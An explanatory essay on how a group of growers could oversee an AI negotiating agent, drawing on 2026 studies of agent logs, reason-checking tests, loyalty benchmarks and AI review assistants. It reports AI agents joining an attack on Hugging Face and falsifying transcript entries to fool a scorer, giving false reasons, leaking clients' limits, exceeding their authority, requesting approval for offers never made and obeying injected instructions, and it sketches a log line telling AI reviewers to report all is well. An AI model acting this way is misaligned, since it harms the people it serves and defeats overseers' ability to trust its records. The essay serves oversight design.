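A human negotiator can settle a price over lunch and leave no record of the conversation. If the growers use an AI agent instead, software can log every message the agent sends, every document it opens and the reasoning it writes out before each step. The record could then be nearly complete, unlike most human agents' records, but it would also be long, and the agent itself would have written much of it.

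### More than anyone can read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

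At 30 seconds an item, one person would need about 583 hours to read all this, or more than fourteen working weeks. If nine growers divided it up, each would spend 65 hours and read only a ninth of it. The researchers also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

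The researchers still worked out how the agents had found one another, which agents had coordinated the work and the order in which the attack unfolded. The written reasoning showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but the entries could also have fooled anyone reading the transcripts.

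The researchers noticed only small, obvious falsifications and could not rule out subtler ones. Their AI classifiers missed some tampering that the researchers knew about from other sources. Between 20 and 50 percent of the agents had shown an interest in tampering, depending on how strictly the classifier applied its criteria. The researchers could not explain why many agents had stopped at the same moment. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to certain dates and seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

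Growers with a log this long could read a random sample, which would help them learn the agent's habits but would probably miss a single disloyal act. Reading 300 of the 70,000 messages would take two and a half hours. If one message in a hundred misleads the buyer, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one message in the whole log reveals the growers' lowest acceptable price, the chance of finding it is 0.4 percent.

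Agents may also act too fast for anyone to step in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists the risk that oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene. Members could respond by approving rules instead of separate acts. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent may act alone only if the probability that an action fits its instructions is high enough, and the required probability rises with the stakes. The growers might let their agent fix a delivery date if it is 80 percent sure that the date is within its instructions, but require 99 percent before it agrees a price. They would then have far fewer decisions to review, but they would need to check that when the agent is 99 percent sure, it is right 99 times in 100.

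### Reasons written for approval

Reading only the agent's explanations could save the growers time, but it may mislead them. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can make the answers more convincing without making them more correct. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this training made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers but did not make the model better at the tasks.

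Explanations can have a similar effect. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025. In their study, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

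Reading a model's private reasoning helps members judge it, but that text may also omit what drove the choice. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) illustrates both points with a simulated company in which AI agents exchanged messages to assign employees to two tasks. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had said in confidence that they would not work with a colleague, Bob, but one of them had to. Another agent kept asking for reasons, and the agents had instructions not to reveal private matters.

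Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, and 41 of these made a specific false claim. An employer who read all the agents' reasoning would have found an admission that the claim was false in only 20 of these 41 cases. In the other 21, the agent had already read the fact that contradicted its claim.

Telling agents to be honest did not fix this. When the researchers added an instruction never to lie, 30 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 28 without it. The number that made false claims without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16. The researchers call this effect small, but it is a problem for the approval test because the instruction made the record look cleaner without improving the agents' conduct.

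### Changing the task to test the record

Lumbroso proposes a way to check an agent's reasons without having to trust them. For each important decision, the agent records the options, its choice, its reason, how confident it is, and what would have made it choose differently. The test then has two steps:

1. A second reader, who may be a person or an AI model, sees only the record. The reader predicts whether the agent's choice would change if the task changed in some stated way.
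2. Someone gives the original task to the same model afresh, once unaltered and once with the change, without showing it the record. The prediction is right if the model's choice changes, or stays the same, as the reader expected.

Suppose three AI agents each sell the growers' harvest to the packing house and write identical records. Each record gives the reason that the exporter pays sixty days late, and adds that the agent would have chosen the exporter if he paid on delivery. One agent really does decide by payment date. Another always picks the packing house. The last picks whichever buyer comes first on its list. In this invented example, the test gives the following results:

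| | Reader's prediction | Decides by payment date | Always picks the packing house | Picks the first buyer listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter pays on delivery | Choice changes | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| Buyers listed in reverse order | Choice stays | Stays | Stays | Changes |
| Correct predictions | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Growers who approve the record | | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

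Growers who read only the records must treat the three agents alike because the records are the same, but the predictions distinguish the agents. Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any real record, so how far approval and accurate prediction diverge in practice is still unmeasured.

A wrong prediction is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because the model may behave erratically or the new run may lack information that the original had. A right prediction doesn't prove that the agent was faithful either. An agent that always sold to whichever buyer bribed it, and recorded this, would be predictable. The growers can use the test to judge whether to believe the stated reason, but they still have to decide whether it was a good one.

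The record also has to contain something to test. Lumbroso audited ten statements from his own projects that were meant to say what would reverse a decision, and all ten instead said what would be lost by reversing it. A reader can't predict anything from "If this is wrong, we lose a week." The test also requires the same version of the model. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could not have used it on the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn that model even from its own staff. Growers therefore need their supplier to keep the model available until after the vote.

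Rerunning a model can expose favouritism that no single file would show. Lumbroso describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and could follow or ignore it without giving a reason. At the same risk score, Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than white defendants did. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared many cases. Nobody can make a judge decide an old case again with one fact altered, but the growers could rerun their agent with the names of two orchards swapped and see whether the payments depend on the fruit or the names.

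### Turning duties into checks

If the growers can say in advance what counts as disloyal, software can search the log for it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five duties from agency law and defines events that show whether an AI agent has kept them. The agent negotiates for one simulated person over matters such as refunds, rent and used goods. The person sets a limit the agent must never go past and a range in which it must ask before agreeing. The table gives one check for each duty and the results for 17 models.

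| Duty | What the software looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | A deal worse than the person's limit | 1–26% of negotiations, depending on the model |
| Authority | A deal or a protected document that needed approval and did not have it | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the person's limit | 2–80% |
| Candour | Asking the person to approve an amount that the other side has not offered | 0–27% |
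| Diligence | Not appealing to a higher level when a company refuses to budge | 44% of such cases, all models together |

Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success if it reaches the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models achieved this in 6 to 75 percent of negotiations. A simple rule-based program achieved it in 92 percent, so the tasks were possible.

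Of the models' 13,755 deals, 48 percent involved at least one breach. In 29 percent of the deals with a breach, the person got more than the limit, so the deal would have looked fine to someone who saw only the result. In one case, a telephone company had offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145, and she got exactly $145. When Liu added one sentence to the rule-following program's messages that revealed the limit, the program's entire gain above the limit disappeared.

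A customer pleased to get $145 would probably approve of this agent, though a better one might have got her more. An automatic check could show her the sentence that revealed her limit. This is better than handing her the whole log, and it works equally well however long the log is.

Liu's software misses hints, however, because it recognises a disclosed limit by finding the figure next to words such as "lowest" or "accept". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, check for hints by giving the agent's message to another model that has not seen the private facts and asking it to infer them. They found that even GPT-5.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, disclosed a tenant's budget in a rental negotiation. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so stronger systems may do better on Liu's checks.

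In both benchmarks, the agent also serves only one person. Nine growers would have to agree on a single minimum price before software could check whether the agent had respected it. If five would accept $8 a crate and four need $9, whether a deal at $8.50 counts as loyal depends on which minimum the group chooses.

### Asking for approval afterwards

Most tests of AI agents measure the harm they cause, but *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the authority a person gave them, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In its simulated company, 31 of 180 agents exceeded that authority by offering the other employee in a dispute a favour, such as reviewing her work, to try to settle the dispute or as a consolation. The employees who would have had to keep these promises had not agreed to them.

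An agent that has overstepped can tell the people it serves and ask them to ratify what it did. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets out when this is enough. A request usually rests on assumptions, for example that the person who says "cancel my reservation" has only one. The paper proposes that an agent may act if, for each assumption, what it has seen shows that the assumption holds, the person has already settled the question, or the agent reports the problem while the act can still be undone. An agent that cancels one of two reservations and then mentions the other is within its authority if the person can get the canceled one back.

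This is a sensible rule for the growers too. Suppose their agent gives the buyer an earlier delivery date than they had allowed, then asks them to approve it. Their approval is worth about as much as permission in advance if they can still withdraw the date at no cost, but less if the buyer has already hired lorries, because backing out would be costly.

Sometimes an agent acts before anyone can approve the action, and the result can't be undone. Taraz and colleagues describe a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's place and could not restore it. The man could approve or disapprove of what the agent had done, but the member who lost the place had no say.

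An agent's request for approval can be misleading. For example, Liu's models generated requests for the person to approve an amount that nobody had offered. The growers should therefore see the buyer's own message next to the agent's request.

### The accountability horizon

Some researchers argue that even a perfect record cannot make certain AI systems accountable. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical proof of this, which depends on what they require of a fair division of responsibility:

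- Nobody is responsible for an outcome without having contributed to it.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds what he or she could have predicted.
- For every kind of outcome, at least one participant has more than a trivial share of the responsibility.
- The shares always add up to the whole.

The last requirement is more demanding than it looks. Law and ordinary morality both allow for accidents that are nobody's fault. They also sometimes hold people responsible for what they could not have foreseen, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's careless act.

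The proof also covers only systems in which people and highly autonomous AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when the growers instruct an agent, read its report and instruct it again. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often the agent does things its supervisor would be very unlikely to choose and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

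Under the theorem, when autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of participants in the smallest loop, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet all four requirements. More oversight or transparency does not help unless it reduces autonomy. To see roughly why, suppose a loop has three participants, and each could have predicted only 20 percent of what happened. If that caps each one's share of responsibility at 20 percent, their shares add up to at most 60 percent, and nobody is responsible for at least 40 percent. The threshold for three participants is two thirds, where three shares of one third each add up to exactly the whole.

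Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their predictions on 3,000 simulated systems. The check supports the mathematics but cannot show that the four requirements are the right ones. A group could drop the last requirement or hold several participants jointly responsible, an option Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest for highly autonomous systems.

The theorem weakens the approval test less than one might expect. The growers can decide that an agent failed them, and stop using it, without first dividing the blame among the agent, its developer and the grower who wrote its instructions. Also, an agent that does only what its supervisor might well have chosen scores zero on one of the two measures, so it stays below the threshold no matter how much it knows that she doesn't. The theorem matters more after the vote, if the growers want somebody to pay for their losses.

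### Assistants that read for the members

The best argument for using an AI assistant is that it can pick out twenty messages for members who cannot read all 70,000. Finding the message in which an agent revealed the growers' limit may take weeks, but checking it takes a minute. If the assistant quotes the passage and shows where it came from, the growers don't have to rely on its opinion of the agent. Each grower could also tell the assistant what to look for, so one with small fruit might ask for every message about grading.

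Assistants can be too lenient, however. In the Hugging Face review, an AI reader described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI reader to look again, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the board, which consisted of other agents taking part in the attack. The researchers relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and some of the agents in the tests had run on the same model.

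An agent could also try to mislead the assistant by including an instruction in its log that tells any AI reader to report that all was well. In Liu's negotiations, models that received instructions hidden in the other side's messages obeyed them in 5 to 57 percent of cases. A person would probably notice such a line in the log, but only if she read that page.

The greatest drawback is that everyone who uses the same assistant makes the same mistakes, as growers who share one summary do. If an assistant misses one serious breach in five and all nine growers rely on it, there is a 20 percent chance that none of them will hear of a particular breach. If they use three such assistants whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1 percent. Only one assistant has to find the passage, because the growers who use the others can then read it for themselves.

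Assistants from different companies may still fail on the same passages, since their developers often train them in similar ways. The growers can check this by planting breaches in copies of old logs and seeing which ones each assistant misses. If two assistants each miss 20 of 100 planted breaches, and their misses are independent, they should miss about four of the same ones. If they miss 18 of the same ones, the second assistant catches only two of the breaches the first one missed, so the growers gain little by paying for both.
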